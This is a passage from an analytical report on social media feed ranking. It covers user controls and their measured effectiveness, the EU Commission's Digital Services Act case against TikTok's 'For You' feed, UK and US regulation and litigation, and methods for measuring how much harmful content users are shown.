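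Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings were moderately correlated with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). The order of their feeds was almost unrelated to X's order (a rank correlation of 0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. The low rank correlation is weak evidence for that, because a score that leaves out predicted engagement could easily produce an unrelated order whatever settings the user chose.

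The slider settings also reflect more than users' values. In separate interviews with 13 people, one participant who cared about nature turned the nature slider down because discussions of it on Twitter brought out the worst in people. Another turned the achievement slider up to get more posts about AI.

People need to be able to recognise a control's effect to tell whether to adjust it. But each experiment lasted one session, and neither tested whether people would keep using such a feed or whether it would protect them from harm.

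### Controls already in use

Bluesky lets outsiders label and rank posts. Anyone can run a labelling service, or labeller, which reads the public stream of posts and attaches labels such as "rude" or "self-harm". For each label, users can choose to hide the post, show it behind a warning, or only display the label. Bluesky's own labeller applies to everyone by default, but users have to find and subscribe to the others, which, as Singh and colleagues note, can limit their reach.

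The operator of a custom feed runs a program that reads the same stream and returns a list of selected posts, and users can switch to that feed whenever they like. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people build feeds from topics, keywords, authors and emotional signals. Users can choose from tens of thousands of these feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Researchers can run them too. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that recommends academic papers and lets its developers compare ranking methods on real users without Bluesky's cooperation.

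These settings give people less control over harm than they seem to. Someone who hides every post labelled "self-harm" can still see an image that fell just below Bluesky's fixed threshold for that label.

Larger platforms mostly offer buttons and topic lists. In June 2026 Instagram extended "Your Algorithm", which lets people choose topics, to its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). People can't use it to request more posts from accounts they already follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month Instagram was testing shortcuts to make the feature easier to reach while scrolling (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*).

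Other systems take instructions in ordinary language. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) tested this with users of the film site Letterboxd. The users found the feature valuable, reported no significant extra effort, and valued the ordinary filters less after getting it. One wanted a good film about food to help explain an anthropological problem, a request no list of genres could meet. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) argues that instructions express conscious goals, whereas engagement often records habits. It proposes keeping a log of each person's instructions, with up and down buttons beside each one in case the system overreacts.

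*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) accepts that control tends to raise satisfaction even when recommendations become less accurate, but points out that some people can't give an instruction because they know only that something about their feed feels wrong. Showing these people what the system has inferred about them may help. A news recommender in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) periodically shows readers the preferences it has inferred and lets them make corrections.

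### Do the buttons work?

In 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, ran the largest outside test, studying YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes how a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups that determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Research assistants then judged about 40,000 pairs of videos to see whether later recommendations were too similar to rejected ones.

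Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the "Not interested" button in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had artificial accounts each watch 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right, and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside a playing video.

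The two results are compatible. The artificial accounts pressed the button repeatedly and stopped watching videos on the topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whichever videos they chose and otherwise used YouTube normally, so they may have watched videos similar to the ones they rejected. The button can evidently work for people who use it persistently and consistently, but real people often don't use it that way.

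Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how TikTok's recommendations change when a user's interest in a topic wavers. They trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made several copies of each account by replaying its viewing record to TikTok's servers from new accounts. In a first test on cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the videos shown to copies that kept watching it, 16% for copies that skipped cooking videos, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history.

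The researchers then ran the full experiment 15 times, five for each topic. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some copies started watching it again while others kept rejecting it. Among copies that had skipped the topic, those that started watching again saw significantly more of it than their counterparts that kept rejecting it in 11 of the 15 runs. Among copies that had used the button, this happened in 5 of the 15.

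TikTok appears to treat "Not Interested" as a penalty that later viewing can outweigh. Most people would probably want this for cooking videos, because tastes change, but for sports betting it could mean that one weak evening undoes a decision to stop. Someone recovering from a gambling addiction needs a limit that stays in place until they deliberately remove it. The platform can't infer from a press of the button whether a person wants a penalty or a lasting limit, so it would have to ask.

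### Deciding together

Individual settings can't determine the defaults, or the limits that protect people other than the viewer. Communities can decide some of these. On Mastodon, for example, each server has its own moderation policy, and people can join a server whose rules they accept. Users of a single large platform would have to agree on a common rule.

One method is to have a jury of users look at example posts, hear arguments and then choose a harm threshold. Suppose five jurors are asked how many wrongful demotions they would accept to prevent one missed harm, and they answer 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100. The median answer is 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 0.048. The average is 35.4, which gives about 0.027. If the strictest juror exaggerates and says 1,000 instead of 100, the average rises to 215.4 and its threshold falls to about 0.005, but the median stays at 20. The median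 threshold would also win a majority vote against any other if each juror prefers thresholds closer to their own.

But the median ignores how much is at stake for each juror. The two who answered 2 and 5 may belong to a group whose posts the classifier often misjudges, and the other three can outvote them every time. Bernstein and colleagues suggest combining democratic participation with a bill of rights, which could prevent a majority from overriding some protections. Participatory design involves affected people earlier, while engineers are still deciding what to measure. Members of that group could then object to the classifier itself instead of arguing over its cutoff.

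Facebook tested a limited form of collective judgement by demoting posts that its users considered "bad for the world". Bernstein and colleagues recount that the change reduced how much people used Facebook, and the company cancelled it. Users had supplied the moral judgement but had no say in whether the company acted on it. A platform could just as easily drop a jury's decision unless it had committed in advance to following it.

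### Who uses the controls, and who gets hurt

Many people never use such controls. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. Nextdoor users rarely used a similar toggle. Defenders of user control can reply that platforms make the controls hard to find. TikTok's button is in the share menu or appears after a long press, and YouTube's takes at least two clicks.

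Mozilla's experiment supports this reply. Volunteers who saw its one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. A few people gave so much feedback that the difference wasn't statistically significant, but when Mozilla excluded them, the rates were 50 and 23 and the difference was significant. The button didn't measurably reduce how much people watched. Still, volunteers for a study of unwanted recommendations are probably more eager than most users to complain about them. Better design can increase the use of controls, but the default will still matter most for people who don't use them.

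A more serious problem is that some harms fall on people who have no control over the setting. A viewer who enjoys the admiring clip of the beating may happily choose the loosest limit, while the victim has to live with the clip's popularity. The platform can answer this by letting people tighten its limit but not loosen it. It would show a post only if

h < min(t_platform, t_user)

The clip scores 0.6, so it passes the platform's threshold of 0.7. A viewer who chooses 0.3 won't see it, and choosing 0.9 has no effect because the platform's threshold still applies. This protects viewers who want more protection, but the victim's safety depends entirely on the platform's threshold. User-set limits therefore work better for diet videos and gore than for harassment or incitement.

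A related worry is that people may use value sliders to shut out every view they dislike. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can shift a value's prevalence from the usual level across all users. A person could then see much less about tradition than most people do, but couldn't remove it completely.

Children and people in crisis may choose settings that hurt them. Someone with anorexia might ask for more videos of very thin bodies, and a system that complied would do more harm than one that ignored the request. Letting users tighten the platform's limit but never loosen it prevents the worst of this, provided that limit is sound, and the platform can set a stricter one for children. When users tighten their own limits, the platform could apply the change at once but make them wait a day to reverse it, so that someone in crisis can't immediately undo a limit they set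 when they were well. The delay would annoy people who had changed their minds, so it makes more sense for gambling or self-harm content than for cooking videos.

A government or platform owner could use the same tools to impose its values, for example by fixing the 19 weights for everyone, with tradition and lawfulness raised and independent thought lowered. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Bluesky already has a mild version of it in its compulsory labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil. These apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't change the labellers' settings. Singh and colleagues report that Bluesky runs them to comply with national legal demands and doesn't list the labels they use. In 2025 only three of the five issued any labels, 115 in total.

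Defenders can reply that engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since pleasure and stimulation were the most prominent values in the feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected. Explicit weights would at least let people see and dispute the choice, just as Bluesky's public records let outsiders count those 115 labels. But seeing a weight doesn't protect someone who isn't allowed to change it. Whoever picks the list of values also has power. None of the 19 sliders is for truthfulness, so users can't use them to ask for more accurate posts.

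## What the law requires of ranking systems

Governments can set limits that neither a platform nor its users may loosen. The main laws on recommender systems in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States don't name a harm score at which a platform must act. They express their harm thresholds in other ways:

| Law | Form of the threshold | What it asks of a platform |
|---|---|---|
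| EU Digital Services Act | A process | Assess the risks of the recommender system and reduce them effectively |
| UK Online Safety Act | Categories of content | Keep some kinds out of children's feeds and make others less prominent |
| New York and California laws on "addictive feeds" | A kind of data | Don't rank posts for children using their personal data unless a parent agrees |
| US consumer protection and product liability law | A judgement after the event | Pay if a court finds the design defective or the company's statements misleading |

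These laws mostly use numbers to define which companies they cover and how large a fine can be. Each platform still has to choose its own harm threshold, and a regulator or court decides later whether the result was good enough.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 27 and 28 apply to all but the smallest platforms, and the other articles below apply only to those with at least 45 million users.

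- Article 27 requires a platform to explain in its terms, in plain language, the main criteria its recommender system uses, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them.
- Article 28 requires platforms that children can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.
- Article 34 requires a platform to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including risks to mental well-being and to fundamental rights such as free expression. It must consider how its recommender system influences them.
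- Article 35 requires measures against those risks that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.
- Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for.
- Article 38 requires at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's interests.

Article 38 is the easiest to check, but it doesn't necessarily reduce harm. A feed that shows everyone the most popular posts involves no profiling, and in the running example it would probably put the admiring clip of the beating first. Article 27 is also easy to satisfy, since a platform can say that watch time matters more than likes without disclosing the weight of either.

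Articles 34 and 35 are more demanding because they concern the effects of the ranking. But the DSA doesn't specify how much a measure must reduce a risk to be effective, so it is easier for an auditor to check whether a company did what it promised than whether it promised enough.

The European Commission, which enforces these duties against the largest platforms, published guidelines on Article 28 in 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but they influence how the Commission judges compliance, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Europe Unveils New Evidence-Based Guidelines to Advance Safer Platform Design for Minors*. Under the guidelines, platforms should classify risks to children as low, medium or high and measure whether their safeguards work.

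They also distinguish implicit signals, such as scrolling and clicks, from explicit ones, such as survey answers and chosen topics. Platforms should avoid using implicit signals to recommend content to children unless doing so is in the child's best interests, and a child's feedback should have a lasting effect on the feed. The same distinction is central to the Commission's case against TikTok, which also covers adults.

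### The case against TikTok's "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaks the DSA. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

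The European Commission, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), explained that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos that may be triggering, such as those about weight loss, the system treats this as a positive sign of interest and recommends more. According to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026), a Commission spokesman listed the possible results as stress, sadness, anxiety, low self-esteem, body dissatisfaction, and the worsening of eating disorders and other mental health problems.

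The Commission alleges two failings:

1. TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommendations could lead people into rabbit holes. Martin reports that TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but investigators thought it had not analysed them properly.
2. TikTok did not take proportionate, reasonable and effective measures. The Commission says that dispersion, TikTok's limit on series of similar videos, doesn't reduce repetition enough, and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. It also says that the "not interested" button stops working after a while, because the system gives viewing time priority over the user's request.

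Kaplan and colleagues' tests with artificial accounts partly support the complaint about the button, since later viewing sometimes brought a rejected topic back.

The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day". They obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from specialists in mental health and system design. An official told reporters that the investigators hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't design their feeds to pass. This is sensible, but it also prevents other companies from running the same test to check whether they comply.

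The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time would be the largest change. In a weighted sum like X's, it would mean setting the weight on every viewing-time prediction to zero.

These changes would help people who watch videos they would rather not see. They would do less for someone with anorexia who asks for diet videos, or for someone who likes and shares sad videos, unless the platform also gave likes and shares less weight. The Commission's announcement gives no figure for how much repetition is acceptable, so TikTok would have to guess how far to cut it.

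TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" claims that distort how TikTok works, and that the platform gives people direct control over what they see. TikTok's statement, quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report, does not identify the supposed errors.

The finding is preliminary, so TikTok doesn't have to change its feed yet. The company can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was repeated, according to IT-Online.

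The actual fine could be much smaller. Stroebele Romero reports that the Commission aims to fix the problem and that earlier fines were far below the maximum. Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

The Commission had already made two preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

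The second, in July, concerned children's public accounts. TikTok already keeps videos by anyone under 16 out of the For You feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) says TikTok should stop recommending videos by 16- and 17-year-olds too. This rule would limit harm to the people who make the videos, which a score of harm to viewers doesn't measure.

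The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

### What TikTok's risk assessment measured

The case depends partly on TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which Isola analysed. In it, TikTok accepts that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm them even when every video follows its rules. TikTok calls such material "Concentrated Content".

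TikTok gives one set of ratings to a category called "Online Engagement Risks", which covers this risk along with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. A reader therefore can't tell how serious TikTok considers repetition, or whether it thinks the risk is greater for children than for adults. Isola also found little information on how often similar videos follow a first one, whether they become more extreme, or whether such sequences keep people watching longer.

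The assessment states no limit on repetition, and the removal figures it offers as evidence do not cover permitted videos. Isola also criticises the evidence on user controls, which measures how many people adopted the controls instead of what effect they had.

She argues that a platform should judge its measures by how often, and for how long, people still receive sequences whose repetition is harmful. TikTok could, for example, report the share of users who see more than 10 videos on a limited theme in any 50, with and without dispersion. This would give regulators and researchers something specific to dispute, though it wouldn't prove that 10 is a safe number.

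Isola thinks the reasoning also applies to other very large platforms with similar feeds, and that they must assess whether one video can lead to a harmful sequence and whether their safeguards interrupt it.

### The proposed KIDS Act

Some European politicians want fixed rules instead of another round of assessments. In 2025 a committee of the European Parliament called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would partly meet that demand.

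Reports differ on how the EU's proposed Kids Act would regulate feeds. According to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026), people under 18 would have no feed based on tracking. Martin reports that platforms would be barred from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children, and that officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

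The law's effect could depend on whether it bans tracking or only bans relying solely on engagement. A ban on tracking would rule out ranking videos by a child's viewing history. Under the other ban, a platform might comply by adding one survey answer to its formula with a tiny weight, which would leave the feed almost unchanged.

The proposal would limit children aged 13 and 14 to an hour of social media a day, through an account that a parent manages. This limit is easy to check, but it is crude because an hour of content about football counts the same as an hour of content about extreme dieting.

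The proposal would also reverse the burden of proof. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that very large platforms would have to show that their services are safe for children and submit compliance plans to independent auditors before introducing relevant features. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the law (Smalley, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, 2026).

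### The United Kingdom's categories

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts some of the relevant moral distinctions into law. It names two groups of content that are harmful to children, and the regulator, Ofcom, has published codes with rules for how recommender systems should treat each. These rules apply to services with a medium or high risk of showing children such content.

| Group | What it includes | Treatment in children's feeds |
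|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography, and content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Keep it out |
| Priority content | Bullying, hateful abuse, serious violence, dangerous stunts, and encouragement to take harmful substances | Make it less prominent |

Ofcom has also identified kinds of harmful content that the Act doesn't name, including content that shames people for their body type and content that promotes hopelessness. A service can use methods other than those in the codes, but it must then show that it meets its duties under the Act.

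The wording on eating disorders distinguishes promoting them from describing recovery. A woman's account of her first relaxed lunch after a year of treatment doesn't encourage or promote an eating disorder. But if she lists everything she ate when she was ill, a reader could use the list as instructions, and the platform has to decide whether the law covers the list.

The wording on violence is broader because it covers realistic depictions of serious violence as well as encouragement, so footage of a beating can qualify without a caption praising it. The Act exempts content from recognised news publishers. In the running example, the admiring clip (A) would probably count as priority content, while the news report (B) would be exempt if a recognised publisher posted it. A witness who posted the same footage as evidence would not be exempt.

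Platforms still need a numerical cutoff, even though the law lists categories of harmful content. The rules on feeds cover content that the available information suggests may be harmful, before a moderator has reached a firm conclusion. If a classifier gives a post a 30% chance of promoting an eating disorder, neither the Act nor the codes specify whether 30% is enough. Platforms must also find out which users are children, so the codes call for highly effective age checks on riskier services.

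The children's duties took effect in July 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Its early penalties were for breaches that are easier to prove than poor feed ranking. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information, and in December it fined AVS Group, a pornography company, £1 million over age checks.

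The government has since announced a ban on social media for under-16s (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). If the ban works, the rules on feeds will mainly protect 16- and 17-year-olds.

### American laws on addictive feeds

In the United States, most laws on ranking systems have come from the states. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that forbid platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, the laws define a feed as addictive if it selects or ranks posts using data about the user or their device. Both laws make exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

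These laws regulate the data used to rank posts, but not the posts' content, so a child can still follow an account that promotes extreme dieting and see every post in chronological order. The laws could also hinder some safeguards. Limiting repeated exposure requires a record of what each child has watched, and on a strict reading, using that record to choose the next video could make the feed legally "addictive".

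New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after the rules become final. From 1 January 2027, California's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to identify minors. In 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block California's restrictions on feeds but blocked a separate rule about displaying like counts.

### Is a ranking protected speech?

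The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to regulate speech, so how far the government can regulate a ranked feed depends largely on whether the feed counts as expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards.

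In a footnote, the court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to how users act online, "without any regard to independent content standards". Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a student note from Harvard Law School, argues that TikTok's recommender system is one of these algorithms and that the First Amendment therefore shouldn't stop states from suing over it.

Illinois and 13 other states took action against TikTok in October 2024, mostly under consumer protection law. Illinois alleges that TikTok's recommender system learns only from interactions, such as likes and viewing histories, not from features of the videos themselves. Zhao proposes using whether a system learns this way as the legal test, because a system that ignores what a video contains does not convey any human preference about content to the viewer.

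At least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss their cases. Some judges relied on the footnote in *Moody*. Others reasoned that features such as endless scroll cause harm regardless of what the videos show, or that the First Amendment doesn't protect a company that knowingly misleads its customers. At this stage judges assume the state's factual claims are true, so these rulings don't establish how TikTok's system works.

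Zhao's test may fail once a court looks at the facts. TikTok told the EU that it limits series of videos on certain themes, and a system can't do that without some information about what the videos contain. Zhao tries to avoid this difficulty by separating recommendation from moderation, but limiting these series involves both. The legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, think the number of algorithms in the exception is "probably close to nil".

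The law professor Jack Balkin also objects that engagement algorithms pursue human goals because people programmed them to. Zhao replies that if showing people relevant posts counts as a message, a chronological feed would be protected speech too. This reply is weaker than it seems because Zhao relies on one justice's separate opinion, not a ruling by the court, to treat chronological feeds as unprotected.

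Stuart Benjamin, also a law professor, compares recommender systems with cable television companies, which chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted and still received First Amendment protection. Zhao answers that a person who picks a popular channel inevitably forms some view of its subject and quality, whereas an algorithm trained only on interactions can't. But a system that takes a harm score as an input does use a judgement about content, even if it ranks mostly by engagement.

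Under Zhao's test, a platform that ranks only by engagement would therefore have the weakest claim to protection. A platform that subtracts a harm penalty applies its own standards, and could argue that the government may not tell it which penalty to use. This could give companies a legal reason to make moral judgements about posts, but also make it harder for states to require better ones.

### Immunity and the 2026 trials

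Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered a lawsuit over the death of ten-year-old Nylah Anderson, who had tried a choking challenge after TikTok recommended a video of it. Relying on *Moody*, the court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them.

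This argument conflicts with the states' argument. *Anderson* removes TikTok's immunity by treating its recommendations as its own speech, which strengthens its claim to First Amendment protection. The states try to remove that protection by arguing that the feed carries no message from TikTok, which makes it easier for the company to say that it only passes on other people's videos. Another federal appeals court disagreed with *Anderson* in 2025, ruling in *M.P. v. Meta* that Section 230 covered Facebook's ranking of posts.

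A third approach avoids the conflict by focusing on the product's design. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective design in a case brought by a woman who said their platforms had damaged her mental health as a child. On 9 June the judge refused a new trial and rejected the companies' Section 230 defence because the verdict depended on design features, not on content.

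On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Instagram had recommended the accounts of potential child abusers to minors, and held Meta liable for $375 million. The verdict concerned recommended accounts, so scoring each post for harm would not have prevented the problem.

Jury verdicts affect how much a company expects to lose, though they don't bind other courts or specify what companies must change. In December 2025 the Hawai‘i Attorney General (2025) sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, under a law with penalties of $500 to $10,000 per violation. The total would be between $50 million and $1 billion if a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 children, and it could be far higher if the court counted every harmful recommendation.

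Settlements can require specific changes without a verdict. TikTok recently settled with Alabama, but European officials told Martin that the agreement doesn't go as deep into the recommendation system as their own case does.

As of December 2026, no American court has established a general standard for an acceptable feed. *Anderson* and *M.P.* still conflict, and the Supreme Court has not answered the question in the *Moody* footnote.

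### Binding design rules or too much suppression?

Supporters of binding rules think the EU acts too slowly because it relies on risk assessments. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding on rabbit holes. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that regulators set no clear standards first but still have to prove that a platform failed. She wants feeds based on people's stated preferences, an end to infinite scroll and autoplay, and a requirement that companies prove compliance with specific evidence.

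Dittmer cites research by Amnesty International, which she presents as her own organisation, showing that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including suicidal content, in less than an hour. She also opposes banning teenagers from social media because she sees it as a quick fix that regulates children instead of companies. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says* that a senior Commission official has made a more practical case for fixed rules, saying that a list of dos and don'ts could speed up enforcement.

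Critics worry that legal pressure makes companies hide too much. The formula for weighing mistakes shows how this could happen. Suppose a company loses 1 unit whether it demotes a harmless post or misses a harmful one, so its best policy is to demote posts whose probability of harm is above 0.5. If a law adds an expected penalty of 19 units for each harmful post missed, the loss from each miss rises to 20 units. The threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.048, and the company demotes posts that are 95% likely to be harmless.

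That isn't excessive if a missed harm really is 20 times as bad as a wrongful demotion. But a penalty may exceed the harm, especially when a law punishes missed harms and does little about wrongful demotions. Posts about recovery from an eating disorder would be among the first to be wrongly demoted, because classifiers easily confuse them with posts that promote eating disorders.

Article 17 of the DSA gives authors some protection by requiring platforms to give reasons when they demote posts as illegal or against the rules. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken this duty by restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without a proper explanation. The duty may not help the author of a permitted diet video that TikTok leaves out of a viewer's feed because the viewer has already seen too many like it, since TikTok isn't accusing that author of breaking a rule.

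Supporters can answer that many design rules don't require anyone to judge a post. A ban on using viewing time applies equally to diet videos, recovery stories and football. Such rules are therefore less likely than the UK's categories to suppress a particular opinion, though they can still change who gets heard. A creator with no followers depends on the platform to predict who might be interested, and a person with a rare illness may find others who have it through recommendations based on viewing history.

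An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the EU should see how its existing and planned rules work together in practice before adding more. A final decision in the TikTok case could clarify what "effective" means, and fixed rules written before then might ban the wrong thing. But the DSA sets no deadline for that decision, and people will keep using the feed in the meantime.

Legislators could also require each platform to publish its own limit on repetition and its error rates, and then hold it to both. The platform would still make the judgements about content, but outsiders could check the results. Such a law could still be challenged in the United States, where in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of California's AB 587 that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the requirement probably violated the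 companies' right to free speech.

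## Measuring how much harmful content people are shown

No one can hold a platform to a limit on harmful content without knowing how much of it users see. The platform has the viewing records but chooses what to publish from them. Outsiders have to survey users, run artificial accounts or collect records from volunteers, and these methods can produce very different estimates for the same app.

### Prevalence

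The usual published figure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to content in a harm category. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1 view in 500, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The figure for Instagram was 0.14–0.15%. Both figures had risen by about 0.05 percentage points over two quarters, an increase Meta attributes to real-world events.

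To estimate how often people see content that breaks its rules, Meta has reviewers label a sample of views and calculates the share that showed such content (*Prevalence*, 2025). For some violations, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, which makes the estimate more precise. The published range is a 95% confidence interval. If violations are too rare to estimate, Meta gives only an upper limit.

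Counting views makes more sense than counting posts, because a post that nobody opens does little damage. But the measure has several gaps:

- It leaves out private messages.
- It counts only what breaks Meta's rules, so 60 permitted diet videos in one evening add nothing.
- It treats every view in a category as equally harmful.
- It doesn't show who saw the content.

The figure can also change while people are shown the same content. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that YouTube's equivalent measure rose slightly after the company tightened its gambling rules. A platform that loosens its rules can likewise report less harm while showing people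 the same videos.

Pinterest measures prevalence every day, using an LLM to label posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples risky-looking posts more often, then gives them less weight. A post that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much, so the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same amount of labelling. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential.

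### What an average hides

Suppose prevalence is 0.1% and every user sees 1,000 posts a week. Each user might see one harmful post, or one user in 100 might see 100 harmful posts, a tenth of that person's feed, while the other 99 see none. Prevalence is the same in both cases, but the second could be an emergency for a small group of people.

Some evidence suggests that harmful content is concentrated among certain users. Meta's researchers surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and sampled what Instagram showed them over three months. Those who often felt bad about their bodies saw three times as much content related to eating disorders as the others, according to PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*, which summarises a Reuters report. The comparison can't establish whether the posts made the teenagers unhappy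 or whether teenagers who were already unhappy were shown more of them.

A random sample of views can't detect this pattern on a very large platform, because hardly anyone appears in the sample twice. The platform would have to choose people at random and then label many views for each. It could then report, for example, how much harmful content the most exposed 1% of users see.

### Asking users

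Surveys can cover private messages and content that the platform permits, because users decide what counts as a bad experience. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that Instagram asked almost 240,000 users about 22 kinds of problem in summer 2021. Meta (2024) gives the results in internal slides that became public through a lawsuit. Each person answered questions about five randomly chosen problems, and 51.6% had experienced at least one of them in the previous week. The share was 54.1% among 13- to 15-year-olds and 31.2% among people aged 45 and over.

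The 22 problems behind those totals included seeing too many advertisements and the app crashing, so 51.6% is not the share of people who saw something harmful. The answers to individual questions are more useful. Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 reported seeing nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026), a Reuters report. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said most sexually explicit images came through private messages, which the prevalence figures exclude.

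Even without private messages, a low prevalence can coexist with alarming survey results. If 0.1% of views are harmful and spread evenly at random, a person who sees 1,000 posts a week has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one harmful post that week. Arturo Béjar, who led the survey, and a colleague said that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence resisted the survey approach. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that a Meta spokesman replied that the company uses both measures and sees no conflict between them.

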